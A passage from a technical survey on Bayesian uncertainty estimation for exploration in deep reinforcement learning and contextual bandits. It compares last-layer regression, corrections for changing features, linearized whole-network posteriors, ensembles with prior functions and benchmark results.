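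The correction can widen the prior only along directions in φ's feature space. In the A and B example there is one feature, so I + MᵀM is a single number k ≥ 1, and the variance at B is 1/(99 + 1/k), which stays below 1/99 (about 0.0101) however large k is. The method estimates M from the training data and applies it to φ(B), so any two states with the same features receive the same correction, even if the earlier layers' gradients at those states are completely different.

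## Features that change during training

Whatever the prior, the last layer's covariance matrix Σ refers to directions in a particular feature space, which training keeps changing. In the running example, the agent has visited a state with features (1,0) nine times, and Σ = diag(0.1, 1). Suppose further training swaps the two features, so that the visited state now has features (0,1) and an unvisited state that had (0,1) now has (1,0). If Σ stays the same, the value variance φᵀΣφ is 1 at the visited state and 0.1 at the unvisited one.

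The predictions need not reveal the problem. If training also swaps the last-layer weights, m goes from (1.8, 0) to (0, 1.8), and every predicted value stays the same, as does the loss. More generally, when the new features are an invertible linear function of the old ones, φ_new = Aφ_old, the covariance matrix that preserves every variance is

Σ_new = A⁻ᵀΣA⁻¹

For the swap, this gives diag(1, 0.1). But training usually changes features in ways that no single matrix A can describe.

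The false confidence is the worse of the two errors. An exploring agent will return to the known state, waste some visits there, and bring the variance back down. It has no reason to go to the unvisited state, so nothing corrects the 0.1. The table shows the results of different remedies after nine more visits to the known state.

| Remedy | Variance at the state with 18 visits | Variance at the unvisited state |
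|---|---|---|
| Recompute Σ from all 18 visits (correct) | 0.05 | 1.00 |
| Recompute Σ from the last nine visits | 0.10 | 1.00 |
| Fade old data by 10 percent per visit | 0.15 | 0.26 |
| Carry on with the stale sums | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| Match the old variance at the visited state | 0.05 | 0.10 |

### Recomputing from stored transitions

The direct remedy is to recompute Σ by running stored transitions through the current network. Riquelme, Tucker and Snoek (2018), in *Deep Bayesian Bandits Showdown*, did this for all their data after every network update, on bandit problems where each action earns its reward immediately. They warn that it may take too much computation in practice.

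At BDQN's size, with 512 features and 100,000 transitions, recomputing Σ takes about 26 billion multiply-adds for the sums and 0.13 billion per action for the inversion. This is practical once every 100,000 steps, but the network takes 25,000 gradient steps in that time, and Σ gets steadily more out of date. Recomputing it after every gradient step would mean processing 100,000 transitions for each minibatch of 32.

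An agent that keeps all its data must recompute the feature vectors for that data each time it retrains, so the total number of recomputed vectors grows with the square of the run length. If it retrains every 400 steps, it recomputes about 31,000 vectors in a run of 5,000 steps and about 3.2 million in a run of 50,000.

A limited buffer caps the computation but loses the information in transitions that have dropped out of it. With σ_p = σ_n = 1, feature vectors of length 1 and 100 stored transitions per action, the variance cannot fall below 1/101, so a Thompson sampling agent never stops exploring. Riquelme and colleagues decided against a limited buffer after seeing signs of catastrophic forgetting, in which a model loses what it learned from earlier data.

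### Fading out old data

Successor Uncertainties, the method that applies Bayesian regression to rewards, keeps a running total instead of a buffer for Σ. At each step, Janz and colleagues multiply the total by a factor ζ slightly below 1 and then add the new feature vector:

Σ⁻¹ = ζᴺ I/σ_p² + (ζᴺ⁻¹φ₁φ₁ᵀ + … + ζφ_{N−1}φ_{N−1}ᵀ + φ_Nφ_Nᵀ)/σ_n²

The Atari experiments use ζ = 1 − 10⁻⁵, so Σ mostly reflects roughly the last 100,000 of 50 million steps. After a swap like the one in the example, the unvisited state's variance would take about 230,000 steps to return from 0.1 to 1. This delay is about half a percent of the run, which is acceptable if the features change slowly.

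Fading also discards valid evidence. With this ζ, after a million steps, 100 visits from early in training count as 0.005 of a visit, even if the features never changed. The formula fades the prior as well, so the variance grows without limit in any direction that no recent state activates, by a factor of about 22,000 per million steps. Schwartz's version of BDQN avoids this because it fades only ΦᵀΦ. In Q-learning, there is a separate reason to fade old data, which is that early bootstrapped labels came from poor estimates and should get less weight anyway.

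### Carrying on with stale sums

The option that takes the least work is to make no correction to Σ as the features change. The agent of O'Donoghue and colleagues applies the rank-one update to Σ at every step, which takes about half a million multiply-adds with 512 features, and never down-weights old contributions or recomputes Σ during training. It scored well on Atari, so a Σ built partly from outdated features doesn't rule out useful exploration, but O'Donoghue and colleagues did not compare it with a version that recomputed Σ.

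Stale sums tend to produce overconfident estimates. Every old feature vector stays in the sum, and as the features change, the old vectors spread over directions that the agent's data no longer cover. In the table, both states have a final variance of 0.10, although the agent has visited one 18 times and never visited the other.

In theory, changing features should be less of a problem in very wide networks, because each weight moves less during training as width grows, and in the limit the features hardly change. Nabati, Zahavy and Mannor (2021), in *Online Limited Memory Neural-Linear Bandits with Likelihood Matching*, checked this by tracking the neural tangent kernel, which measures the similarity between two inputs using the gradients of the network's output. They trained networks of width 50 to 1,024 on a dataset about space shuttle radiators. The kernel drifted less in wider networks,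 but it still changed for a significant part of training. The check could also miss some drift, because swapping two hidden units leaves the kernel unchanged but makes Σ wrong.

### Matching the old variances

A further option is to translate what Σ knows into the new features. Zahavy and Mannor (2019), in *Neural Linear Bandits*, call this likelihood matching. For each action, their agent does the following whenever it retrains the network:

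1. It computes the old variance φ_oldᵀΣφ_old for every stored transition.
2. It trains the network and computes the new features φ_new of the same transitions.
3. It looks for a matrix S such that φ_newᵀSφ_new is as close as possible to the old variances. S must be a valid covariance matrix, which makes this a semidefinite program, a standard type of optimization problem over matrices.
4. It restarts the regression with S as the prior covariance and the network's own last-layer weights as the prior mean, and adds the stored transitions.

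S carries over evidence from transitions that have left the buffer, but it preserves the variance only at stored states. In the example, the stored states fix the entry of S for the second feature at 0.1 but do not constrain the entry for the first. Nabati and colleagues find S by gradient descent from the old Σ, which in this case leaves the first entry at 0.1. The variance at the unvisited state therefore remains too low.

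This gap is large in practice. The experiments used 50 features and 100 stored transitions per action, while a symmetric 50 × 50 matrix has 1,275 free entries. The published algorithms match each action only at states where the agent took that action. Step 3 doesn't need labels, so they could match each action at every state in the buffer. This would help with actions the agent hasn't tried in those states, but not with states it hasn't visited.

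Zahavy and Mannor show that matching can be exact when the expected reward is linear in every set of features that training produces and the relevant matrices are invertible. S is then the A⁻ᵀΣA⁻¹ above, and the regression gives the same answer it would if the agent had kept all its data. They concede that this assumption defeats the purpose of using a neural network, because an agent that already had such features wouldn't need to learn any.

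The first version took 10 to 30 seconds on a laptop to solve one semidefinite program, and it needs one per action at each retraining. With seven actions and retraining every 400 steps, this would take 14 to 42 minutes in a run of 5,000 steps. Nabati and colleagues replaced the solver with a single gradient step each time the network trains, followed by a projection that removes any negative eigenvalues. This suits small layers, but with 512 features an ordinary projection takes at least as much work as the inversion, and 25,000 projections would take more than 3 trillion operations, well above the number needed to recompute Σ once from 100,000 transitions. Nabati and colleagues point to a faster projection for small batches.

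Their pseudocode, as printed, also adds the whole buffer to the prior at every step, so it counts each transition once per step for as long as the transition stays in the buffer. The variance would then shrink faster than the evidence justifies.

### Experiments on forgetting

Zahavy and Mannor tested forgetting on the shuttle dataset, where choosing the right one of seven actions earns a reward of 1. The agent retrained its network every 400 steps. With a small buffer and no covariance prior, its regret jumped after each retraining because it went back to trying actions it had already learned were bad. Likelihood matching greatly reduced these jumps. Over 5,000 steps, the agent earned a total reward of 4,825 with matching, 4,623 with the buffer alone and 4,781 with full recomputation, so forgetting reduced the reward by about 4 percent on this problem.

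The later paper compares the remedies on 11 datasets, with 5,000 steps and ten runs each. A score of 0 matches a random agent, and 1 matches the best method on that dataset.

| What the agent does when the features change | Mean score | Median score |
|---|---|---|
| Recomputes Σ from all data | 0.914 | 0.970 |
| Matches the old variances | 0.917 | 1.000 |
| Carries on with stale sums | 0.832 | 0.941 |
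| Uses only the buffer | 0.588 | 0.686 |
| Uses the buffer and a prior for the mean, but not the covariance | 0.572 | 0.679 |

A prior for the mean alone didn't help, so the loss comes from forgetting the covariance. Buffer size also had little effect on the agent with matching but a large effect on the agent without it.

Stale sums did better than the mean suggests. More than half of their deficit relative to matching comes from one dataset, on Scania truck faults. A random agent earns 4,663 out of 5,000 there, so the large gap in normalized score amounts to at most about 3 percent of the total reward. Without this dataset, the average gap shrinks from 0.085 to 0.045.

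Matching doesn't always work. On a dataset of epileptic seizures it scored 0.684, while full recomputation scored 1. In the 2019 experiments, matching did worse than the buffer alone on two of ten datasets, one of joke ratings and one of smartphone sensor data. The 2021 version did slightly better than full recomputation on both datasets. The agent with full recomputation also trained its network in bursts every 400 steps, while the others trained at every step.

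These tests mostly penalize an agent for exploring too much. Riquelme and colleagues, whose benchmark supplied many of the datasets, say that some of the datasets don't require significant exploration, so they designed the wheel bandit. An agent that forgets keeps exploring and loses reward, while one that is falsely confident about unvisited states may lose very little. The experiments are therefore better evidence about the first column of the earlier table than about the second. All the rewards were also immediate, and Nabati and colleagues leave reinforcement learning, where the labels change along with the features, to future work.

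### Fixed features

All these remedies would be unnecessary if the features didn't change. Li, Li and colleagues (2022) write in *HyperDQN* that randomized least-squares value iteration is practical only if the agent knows good features in advance and those features stay fixed during training. Their agent avoids both requirements by training a second network to produce last-layer weights.

The second condition concerns computation. With fixed features, the agent only has to add φφᵀ to its total for each new transition, about 260,000 multiply-adds at 512 features. If the features change, it has to recompute the entire sum, and Li and colleagues point out that on Atari this can involve more than a million transitions, or about 260 billion multiply-adds. They add that the agent can also update Φᵀy incrementally. But the labels of old transitions change with every new draw, so the agent still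 has to recompute the mean.

The first condition, which concerns accuracy, conflicts with the second in deep reinforcement learning because an agent normally gets good features by training them. The features available from the start come from a randomly initialized network. Li and colleagues say that these represent the Q-function poorly and that the method often performs badly with them.

Pretraining is an obvious way to satisfy both conditions. A developer trains a network on related data, freezes every layer except the last, and runs the regression on the frozen features. The rank-one update is then exact, the agent can store each feature vector once instead of recomputing it, and Σ always describes the features in use. The quality of the features depends on the pretraining, as the *RewardUQ* comparison of reward models showed.

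Freezing the features fails when the task depends on a distinction that the pretrained network discarded. Suppose the frozen map gives states A and B the same single feature, 1, although A is worth 1 and B is worth 0. After 99 visits to each, with σ_p = σ_n = 1, the regression estimates both values at 0.50 with a standard deviation of 0.07. Both estimates are off by about seven standard deviations, and more visits only make the agent more certain of them. A network that was still training could learn to separate the two states.

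An exploring agent is especially prone to this failure because it seeks out states unlike those in the pretraining data. In this example the agent visits both A and B, so the errors would show up in the labels. If it has visited only A, feature collapse occurs again, and there are no labels at B to check the low variance against.

A compromise is to freeze the features for long stretches, retrain them occasionally and recompute Σ each time. Riquelme and colleagues similarly suggest updating the network and the regression on different timescales. Longer stretches require fewer recomputations and keep Σ accurate for longer, but they also delay when the network can learn a distinction it has missed.

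## Measured comparisons of last-layer and wider uncertainty

Freezing the features keeps Σ accurate, but φᵀΣφ still leaves out the between-map variance, which is the disagreement between feature maps that fit the data equally well. This was nearly all of the uncertainty in the example with states A and B, but we need experiments to find out how much it matters in real networks. *Is the Last Layer Sufficient for Uncertainty Quantification?* makes the strongest case that it matters little (Wilson, van der Heide and colleagues, 2026; a different Wilson from the one who defended deep kernel learning). It compares uncertainty about the last layer with uncertainty about every weight in the network and concludes that the last layer is enough.

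### Linearizing the whole network

A posterior over all of a network's weights has no closed form, because the output isn't linear in the earlier ones. Linearization gets around this by approximating the network near its trained weights θ̂:

Q(s; θ) ≈ Q(s; θ̂) + g(s)ᵀ(θ − θ̂)

The gradient g(s) lists how much the value changes per unit change in each weight. The approximation is linear in θ, so Bayesian linear regression applies as before, with g(s) in place of φ(s). The gradient for a last-layer weight is simply its feature, so g(s) consists of φ(s) and a much longer vector h(s) for the earlier weights. With σ_p = 1, the matching Gaussian process has the kernel

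k(s, s′) = φ(s)ᵀφ(s′) + h(s)ᵀh(s′)

This sum is the neural tangent kernel. Without the h term, it is the last-layer kernel, which Wilson and colleagues call the conjugate kernel. The exact covariance matrix for all 680,000 weights of the first Atari network would have about 460 billion entries, so practical methods approximate it.

A tiny network shows what the h term can add. Its inputs (x₁, x₂) are (1,0) in state A and (1,1) in state B. It computes one feature, φ = u₁x₁ + u₂x₂, and the value wφ. Suppose training on A, where the label is always 1, ends with u₁ = 1, u₂ = 0 and w = 1, so that φ = 1 in both states. After 99 visits to A, with σ_p = σ_n = 1, the last-layer variance is 0.01 in both states.

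The gradient with respect to (w, u₁, u₂) is (1,1,0) at A and (1,1,1) at B. Visits to A give no information about u₂, so linearizing the whole network gives a variance of 0.01 at A and 1.01 at B, which recovers the uncertainty that collapse had hidden.

This fix depends on w, however, because the gradients for u₁ and u₂ are wx₁ and wx₂. If all rewards have been zero and training has brought w to zero, both gradients are zero and the variance at B returns to 0.01. The same happens in any network with a linear last layer, since backpropagation multiplies every earlier gradient by w. An agent that has not yet found a reward may therefore gain little from including the earlier layers in the calculation.

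With the same data and prior, treating more weights as uncertain never lowers the variance. Raha, Khare and Patra (2026), in *Optimality of Sub-network Laplace Approximations*, prove this for any subset of weights, on average over inputs like the training data. It also holds at each input. The variance is the largest value of (gᵀv)²/(vᵀΩv) over all directions v, where g is the gradient of the network's output with respect to its weights and Ω is the inverse of the covariance matrix. Treating some weights as known rules out some directions, which cannot raise the maximum.

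### Model evidence

Wilson and colleagues compare the two kernels by their Bayes free energy, which is the negative logarithm of the marginal likelihood, so lower is better. The earlier formula applies, with y replaced by r, the differences between the labels and the model's prior mean. Their theorem gives the limit of the free energy per label for a network with random, untrained weights, as the number of data points and the width of every layer grow in proportion. When the layers are very wide compared with the data, both kernels can reach the lowest possible value, ½(1 + log 2π), or about 1.42. When the data far outnumber the width, only the full kernel can reach it, and the last-layer kernel's free energy grows without limit as the assumed noise goes to zero, because d features can't fit more than d arbitrary labels.

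That exception is the usual situation in deep reinforcement learning. Wilson and colleagues give the example of a ResNet50 image classifier with 2,048 last-layer features and 1.28 million training images, or about 625 images per feature. BDQN has 512 features, so 100,000 transitions give it 195 per feature, and its full replay buffer gives it nearly 2,000.

The theorem also assumes nearly orthogonal inputs and labels drawn independently from a standard Gaussian, unrelated to the inputs. The minimum of 1.42 is the entropy of such a label. A model reaches it by treating every point as unrelated to every other. That is correct for random labels, but we learn little from it about how to generalize from one state to another. Wilson and colleagues acknowledge that their assumptions keep the result from being directly connected to networks trained on realistic data.

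They argue that the last layer's disadvantage is an artefact of random weights. On synthetic data, two image datasets and several small regression datasets, the last-layer kernel had a lower free energy than the full kernel at the end of training. But the formula almost guarantees this result. They use the trained network as the prior mean, so r shrinks towards zero and only the determinant distinguishes the kernels. The full kernel adds h(s)ᵀh(s′) to the last-layer kernel, so at the same scales its determinant can't be smaller. A model with K = 0, which has no epistemic uncertainty, would have a lower free energy than either.

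### Regression results

The experiments are better evidence than the theory. To draw a sample from either posterior, Wilson and colleagues add random noise to the trained weights, then run gradient descent on the linearized network until it fits the data again. They repeat this and use the spread of the samples as the uncertainty estimate. For the last-layer posterior, they perturb and retrain only the last-layer weights.

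Across nine regression datasets, uncertainty over the full network gave no visible benefit compared with last-layer uncertainty. The last-layer method had the better negative log-likelihood (a score that penalizes both errors and error bars that are too wide or too narrow) on seven of the nine, though most of the gaps are smaller than the variation between runs. The clearest gap is on a dataset for predicting a song's release year, where the last-layer method scored 0.40 and the full-network method 0.65 (lower is better).

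The comparison tunes each method's variance scale separately on validation data, which by design removes one difference between the methods. Raha and colleagues proved that the last layer underestimates the variance from the full calculation, but a larger scale can make up for that on average. In a one-dimensional illustration, Wilson and colleagues used a scale of √2000 for the last layer and √200 for the whole network. An exploring agent has no validation labels from states it hasn't reached, though in practice people tune its exploration scale anyway, as O'Donoghue and colleagues did on Atari.

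The test points also came from random splits, so they resembled the training data. In Thakur and colleagues' tests with a gap in the data, the ordinary last layer usually showed little more uncertainty inside the gap than outside. A single multiplier can't correct that, because it widens the error bars everywhere by the same factor.

The sampling method assumes noise-free labels, which makes the last-layer results harder to interpret. Without noise, the exact posterior has no variance in any direction that the data cover. In the running example, one visit each to (1,0) and (0.6, 0.8) would fix both weights and leave no uncertainty. Trained networks usually have far more data points than last-layer features, so some variance remains only because many feature directions are nearly unused and gradient descent stops before converging along them. Wilson and colleagues explain this and suggest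 that it may help. The last layer's uncertainty therefore depends partly on how long the sampler runs, whereas φᵀΣφ with a positive σ_n does not.

### Images and text

For image classifiers, Wilson and colleagues measured how well the uncertainty separates correctly classified images from misclassified ones and from unfamiliar kinds of images, on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. Across eight tests, the full linearization was on average 0.6 to 1.1 percent worse than the last layer at detecting mistakes and 1.2 to 1.8 percent better at detecting unfamiliar images, depending on how they computed the uncertainty. The differences are small, but detecting unfamiliar inputs is closer to exploration than detecting mistakes is.

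The table shows the scores for unfamiliar images on the six tests with larger networks. The uncertainty measure is mutual information, which measures how much the sampled predictions disagree. The ensemble consists of ten separately trained networks.

| Training images | Last layer | Whole network, linearized | Ensemble |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST (digits) | 0.985 | 0.986 | 0.994 |
| FashionMNIST (clothing) | 0.975 | 0.985 | 0.998 |
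| CIFAR-10 (10 kinds of object) | 0.900 | 0.907 | 0.919 |
| CIFAR-100 (100 kinds of object) | 0.878 | 0.887 | 0.891 |
| SVHN (house numbers) | 0.906 | 0.935 | 0.957 |
| ImageNet (1,000 kinds of object) | 0.918 | 0.895 | not run |

The ensemble did best and the last layer did worst on all five tests that included an ensemble. On house numbers, the last layer rated the familiar image as more uncertain in 9.4 percent of pairs, compared with 4.4 percent for the ensemble. However, the last layer did best on ImageNet. On two further tests with a much smaller network, the full linearization beat the ensemble, and the last layer trailed it by about 5 percent. The last layer also did best of the three on CIFAR-100 when uncertainty was measured by the variance of the predicted probability. The scores have no error bars, so the narrowest gaps may be due to chance.

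On CIFAR-10, the last-layer method took 34 seconds, the whole-network method seven and a half minutes, and the ensemble about 48 hours. The ensemble's time includes training ten networks, but the other two times exclude training the one network each method starts from. With that training included, the ensemble takes roughly ten times as long as either.

The language test used GPT-2, with 124 million parameters, fine-tuned to judge whether film reviews are positive. The uncertainty estimates were scored on how well they identified the model's mistakes. Over five runs, the full linearization scored 0.842 with a standard deviation of 0.015, and the last layer scored 0.823 with a standard deviation of 0.025. The last layer took 0.26 hours instead of 2.55 and used 21 gigabytes of memory instead of 71. Wilson and colleagues report no statistical difference between the scores. With only five runs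 this variable, a true difference of 0.02 could easily go undetected, but even if the difference is real, many users would accept it for a tenfold speed-up. The test didn't include any unfamiliar text.

### Uncertainty in the features or in their use

Wilson and colleagues conclude that a network's epistemic uncertainty lies in how it uses its features rather than in the features themselves. Their experiments can't establish this, because both methods they compare start from the same trained network. Linearizing the network in all its weights accounts for small changes to the feature map that training found, but not for the maps that training might have found from another random start, which may group the inputs quite differently. Raha and colleagues, who also linearize networks, say such posteriors describe uncertainty locally, around one solution.

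Wilson and colleagues report that the ensemble did best overall, and it is the only method in the comparison with several distinct feature maps. Gillis and Trappenberg likewise find in their survey that the strongest uncertainty estimates come from methods that train several full networks to different solutions. Some distance-preserving single networks also do well, so the number of feature maps isn't the only thing that matters.

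The experiments support the narrower conclusion that, for a single trained network with a well-tuned scale, adding local uncertainty about the earlier weights improves the estimates only slightly on inputs like the training data, and somewhat inconsistently on others. None of the experiments involves an agent whose uncertainty determines which data it collects next.

### The case for including earlier layers

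Calvo-Ordoñez and colleagues reach nearly the opposite conclusion. Their paper appeared a few months before that of Wilson and colleagues, who cite it. Their method, described earlier, widens the last layer's prior to imitate the full neural tangent kernel. The table compares it with three other methods on five regression datasets, again by negative log-likelihood, where lower is better.

| Dataset | Ordinary last layer | Variational last layer | Widened prior | Ensemble |
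|---|---|---|---|---|
| Boston housing | 2.78 | 2.75 | 2.61 | 2.48 |
| Concrete strength | 3.39 | 3.19 | 3.10 | 3.15 |
| Building energy | 0.92 | 0.74 | 0.75 | 0.94 |
| Power plant output | 2.82 | 2.78 | 2.78 | 2.75 |
| Wine quality | 1.03 | 1.05 | 1.00 | 0.98 |

The widened prior beat the ordinary last layer on every dataset. It scored 0.96 at separating white wines from the red wines it had trained on, compared with 0.88 for the ordinary last layer. But the variational last layer of Harrison and colleagues, which has no uncertainty about the earlier weights, scored 0.95 on the wines. On CIFAR-10, the widened prior raised the score for unfamiliar images from 0.88 to 0.91 on house numbers and from 0.62 to 0.65 on similar photographs.

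The two papers' results probably differ mostly because of the variance scale. In Calvo-Ordoñez and colleagues' equations, the ordinary last layer has a prior with unit variance, and their correction enlarges that prior. When Wilson and colleagues set the scale separately for each method, the larger kernel loses most of its advantage. The variational layer's good results, both here and on the wheel bandit, also support this explanation.

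Calvo-Ordoñez and colleagues also give a condition under which their shortcut is exact. If the full gradients of the training points span no more directions than the last-layer features do, then h(s) is a linear function of φ(s) on those points. They found that a few directions dominate the kernel's spectrum in their networks, but they caution that this alone doesn't show that the last-layer features capture those directions.

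The condition covers only the training points, and the error bound has a separate term for new points. In the tiny network the condition holds exactly at A, where h = (1,0) and φ = 1. The shortcut therefore predicts h = (1,0) at B as well, but the true value is (1,1), so it gives B a variance of 0.01 instead of 1.01.

### The Deep Bayesian Bandits benchmark

Before either of these papers, Riquelme and colleagues tested uncertainty methods by the decisions they lead to. Their 2018 benchmark turns eight real datasets into contextual bandits, in which the agent sees a description of the situation, chooses an action, and learns the outcome of only that action. In the mushroom dataset, for example, each mushroom is a new situation.

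All the neural networks had two hidden layers of 100 units, and most trained on 20 or 100 batches of data after every 20 decisions. The agents chose actions by Thompson sampling, apart from some greedy baselines. The researchers tested most methods in three versions, one with settings they guessed and two with settings tuned on a single dataset each, because a real agent can't be tuned in advance on the problem it will face. Each result is an average over 50 runs.

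The table gives each method's average rank over the three versions' best and worst. It also gives each method's regret on two datasets with the guessed settings, as a percentage of a random agent's regret. Lower is better, and the random agent ranked 51.

| Method | Average rank, best to worst version | Regret, Statlog | Regret, Covertype |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear regression on the raw inputs | 13.9 to 18.1 | 7.3 | 34.0 |
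| Neural-linear (regression on learned features) | 17.4 to 22.4 | 0.9 | 29.9 |
| Bootstrapped networks | 22.4 to 22.9 | 0.7 | 26.2 |
| Greedy network, no uncertainty | 28.7 to 30.7 | 2.9 | 27.7 |
| Variational network, every weight uncertain | 34.4 to 39.8 | 12.6 | 58.2 |
| Alpha-divergence network, every weight uncertain | 44.3 to 47.0 | 19.4 | 39.4 |

The neural-linear agent ranked far ahead of the two methods that put a distribution on every weight, which did worse than a network with no uncertainty estimate. Plain linear regression ranked best overall, which suggests that several of the datasets didn't need deep features. But on the Statlog shuttle data, linear regression had eight times the regret of the neural-linear agent.

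On the wheel bandit, one action gives a reward of 1.2 everywhere. The other four give 1.0, except in an outer ring, where the quadrant determines which one of them gives 50. The parameter δ sets the size of the ring, which covers 75 percent of the disc at δ = 0.5 and 2 percent at δ = 0.99. Riquelme and colleagues judged neural-linear probably the best method there, and the greedy networks had almost ten times as much regret. Bootstrapped networks did about as badly as the greedy ones, possibly because they all made similar predictions after training on so few large rewards. Ensembles with prior functions address this by making the networks' predictions differ where there is no data.

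### Why good supervised uncertainty did not carry over

Riquelme and colleagues trace much of the failure to unfinished training. In supervised learning, a variational network can train until its uncertainty settles, but an agent must act at every step on whatever the network has learned so far, and a half-trained uncertainty estimate can lead to very bad decisions. They checked this by applying the variational method to a linear model, where they could compute its ideal solution exactly. More training steadily reduced the regret but never brought it down to that of the exact solution. The amount of training had a much larger effect than the difference between the ideal variational solution and the true posterior. The neural-linear agent avoids the problem because its regression can be solved exactly at any time, however rough the features are.

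The other difficulty is that a score on a fixed dataset can't detect how a poor posterior affects the data the agent collects. A poor posterior can make the agent repeat one mediocre action, so its estimates for that action become accurate while its estimates for the others stay near the prior. By then the approximate posterior may closely match the exact posterior for the same data, although the agent has already lost most of the reward.

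A closer approximation to the posterior doesn't always lead to better decisions. Riquelme and colleagues tried two ways of dropping the correlations from a linear posterior. If two weights each have variance 1 and their correlation is 0.9, their difference has variance 0.2. Keeping only the diagonal of the covariance matrix Σ raises this to 2, so the agent samples implausible combinations of weights and explores far too much. Keeping only the diagonal of Σ⁻¹ gives each weight a variance of 0.19, below the true value of 1. In a problem with 20 actions, the narrower version had lower regret than the exact posterior, and the wider one did very badly once the number of dimensions grew.

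The benchmark provides little evidence about whether modelling feature uncertainty is useful, though it is often cited in favour of last-layer methods. The networks with a distribution on every weight did worse mainly because they were trained too briefly, so their results don't show how well an accurate posterior over all weights would perform.

### Later bandit comparisons

Raha and colleagues come closer to testing this directly on the wheel bandit. Their network has 11,001 weights, about 100 of them in the last layer. They fix the number of uncertain weights at 100 or 500 and vary only which weights those are. One of their methods picks the weights with the largest average squared gradients, and the other also accounts for correlations between weights. At δ = 0.95, over 16,000 decisions and 25 runs, both had substantially lower regret than existing ways of choosing a subset, including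 using the last layer alone.

This suggests that the last layer is not the best place to spend a fixed number of uncertain weights. The compute isn't quite equal, though, because the agent must calculate gradients through the whole network for every action it considers, whereas a last-layer agent needs only the features. The comparison also omits the variational last layer, which had 4.8 percent of a random agent's regret at this difficulty, compared with 11.4 percent for ordinary neural-linear regression, in results collected by Calvo-Ordoñez and colleagues.

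*Martingale Posterior Neural Networks for Fast Sequential Decision Making* (2025) reports a contrasting result on a bandit version of handwritten digit recognition. Averaged over ten runs, the agent with a full covariance matrix for its last layer earned more reward than one with a simplified (low-rank) covariance across all layers. An accurate covariance for the last layer can therefore work better than a rough one for the whole network when memory for the matrix is limited.

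There is much less evidence of this kind for reinforcement learning than for bandits, where an agent doesn't have to carry uncertainty back from later states. Janz and colleagues accounted for computation when they compared Successor Uncertainties with bootstrapped DQN, but the two agents also pass uncertainty between states differently, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of which weights are treated as uncertain.

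A fair test would use the same network, targets and tuning budget for both methods, and would give the last-layer agent as much computing time as the wider method, which took ten times as long on GPT-2. A last-layer Q-learning agent could use the extra time to recompute Σ more often as the features change, which might improve its exploration more than linearizing the earlier layers would.

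## Methods that make more than the last layer uncertain

Linearizing a trained network accounts for small changes to its feature map, but not for different maps that would have fitted the data equally well. To represent those, an agent needs several networks, or one network that can produce many different value functions.

Random weights don't always give a useful estimate of uncertainty. Dropout, which switches off random units, gives varied predictions from a single network. But Osband and colleagues prove in their 2018 paper on prior functions that, with a fixed dropout rate, the spread of these predictions is the same whether the agent has seen each observation once or a thousand times. Training minimizes an average loss, and duplicating the whole dataset doesn't change that average, so the trained network is the same.

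### Ensembles with prior functions

An ensemble method trains several value networks in parallel. Bootstrapped DQN picks one network at random for each episode and acts greedily on its values. Each transition has a 50 percent chance of entering each network's data, so the networks learn from different subsets.

Before the first reward, every subset contains only zero labels, and all the members may learn to predict zero everywhere. Osband and colleagues therefore add a fixed random network p_k to each member, so that it predicts f_k + p_k, and train only f_k. In visited states, f_k learns to offset p_k so that the sum fits the labels. Elsewhere the sum depends on how the two networks generalize, so the members' predictions usually still differ.

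In the linear Gaussian case, this procedure produces exact posterior samples. For one sample:

1. Draw ŵ from the prior N(0, σ_p² I). The prior function is φᵀŵ.
2. Add independent noise zᵢ from N(0, σ_n²) to each label yᵢ.
3. Find the v that minimizes Σ(yᵢ + zᵢ − φᵢᵀ(ŵ + v))² + λ|v|², with λ = σ_n²/σ_p².
4. Return u = ŵ + v.

For the proof, substitute v = u − ŵ. The objective becomes

Σ(yᵢ + zᵢ − φᵢᵀu)² + λ|u − ŵ|²

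which is the ridge regression centred on a prior draw that randomized least-squares value iteration (RLSVI) can use. As shown for that method, its solution is Gaussian with the posterior mean m and covariance Σ, so u is an exact posterior sample.

In the example with nine visits to (1,0) and labels that average 2, suppose the prior draw is (0.7, −1.3) and the added noise happens to average zero. Training then gives u = (1.87, −1.3). The first component ends up close to the label average, and the second keeps its prior value because the data don't cover that direction.

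With neural networks, each ensemble member also learns its own feature map, so the spread of their predictions includes the between-map variance that last-layer regression omits. In the example with states A and B, members would predict about 1 at B if they learned map 1 and about −1 if they learned map 2. However, the share of members that learn each map depends on initialization and training and need not match the map's posterior probability.

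An ensemble also propagates uncertainty from later states to earlier ones. Each member computes its labels from its own target network, including its prior function, and keeps its own subset of the data. Each member therefore learns a consistent value function for one perturbed version of the problem, much as RLSVI does when it reuses its noise.

Osband and colleagues tested ensembles of 20 small networks on deep-sea grids of size 5 to 60, with up to 500,000 episodes and five seeds. They compared an ensemble without a prior, one with a penalty for moving away from random initial weights, and one with prior functions. All three beat ε-greedy, but only the ensemble with prior functions solved large grids, and its learning time grew roughly as the cube of the grid size. The penalty gave little or no benefit at any strength, although it is as exact as prior functions in the linear case. Osband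 and colleagues suggest that penalizing a large network's many weights controls its outputs poorly and forces the initial weights to act as both the prior and the starting point for training.

When a new state comes within reach, the ensemble only needs one member that values it highly enough to go there. The prior functions don't need to contain a good policy, which would be exponentially unlikely.

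The ensemble with prior functions was also the only successful agent on a pole-balancing task in which the pole starts hanging down, movement is penalised and only a balanced, centred pole earns a reward. An ensemble without priors, an ε-greedy DQN and a strong distributional agent never earned a positive reward. On Montezuma's Revenge, the prior functions changed behaviour markedly, though the experiment used only three seeds. The ensemble members shared their convolutional layers there to save computation, so their trained parts couldn't disagree about anything those layers discarded.

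The main drawback of an ensemble is having to train and store every member. An ensemble also contains only a few draws. If an action has a 1 percent posterior probability of being best, there is an 82 percent chance that none of 20 independent members ranks it first. In that case, the agent won't try the action until training changes the members.

### A Gaussian over every weight

Epistemic value estimation, by Schmitt and colleagues, keeps one network and puts a Gaussian distribution on all its weights. The trained weights are the mean, and the variance of weight i is

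1 / (nω(fᵢ + ε))

Here n is the number of steps taken, ω scales exploration and ε is a tiny constant. The term fᵢ is a running average of the squared gradient of the loss with respect to the weight. If changing a weight would strongly affect the fit to the data, fᵢ is large and the weight's variance is small.

The justification is the Bernstein–von Mises theorem. For a well-behaved model with enough independent data, the posterior is close to a Gaussian centred on the best fit, with covariance equal to the inverse Fisher information divided by the number of data points. Averaged squared gradients estimate the diagonal of the Fisher information. Schmitt and colleagues acknowledge that neural networks in reinforcement learning don't satisfy all the theorem's assumptions.

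In the tiny network from the discussion of linearization, the weight u₂ affects the value only in state B, so visits to state A give u₂ a gradient of zero and leave its variance at the maximum. Networks sampled with this method therefore give nearly the same value at A but different values at B, whereas last-layer regression gave both states a variance of 0.01. But like linearization, this method misses alternative solutions far from the trained one.

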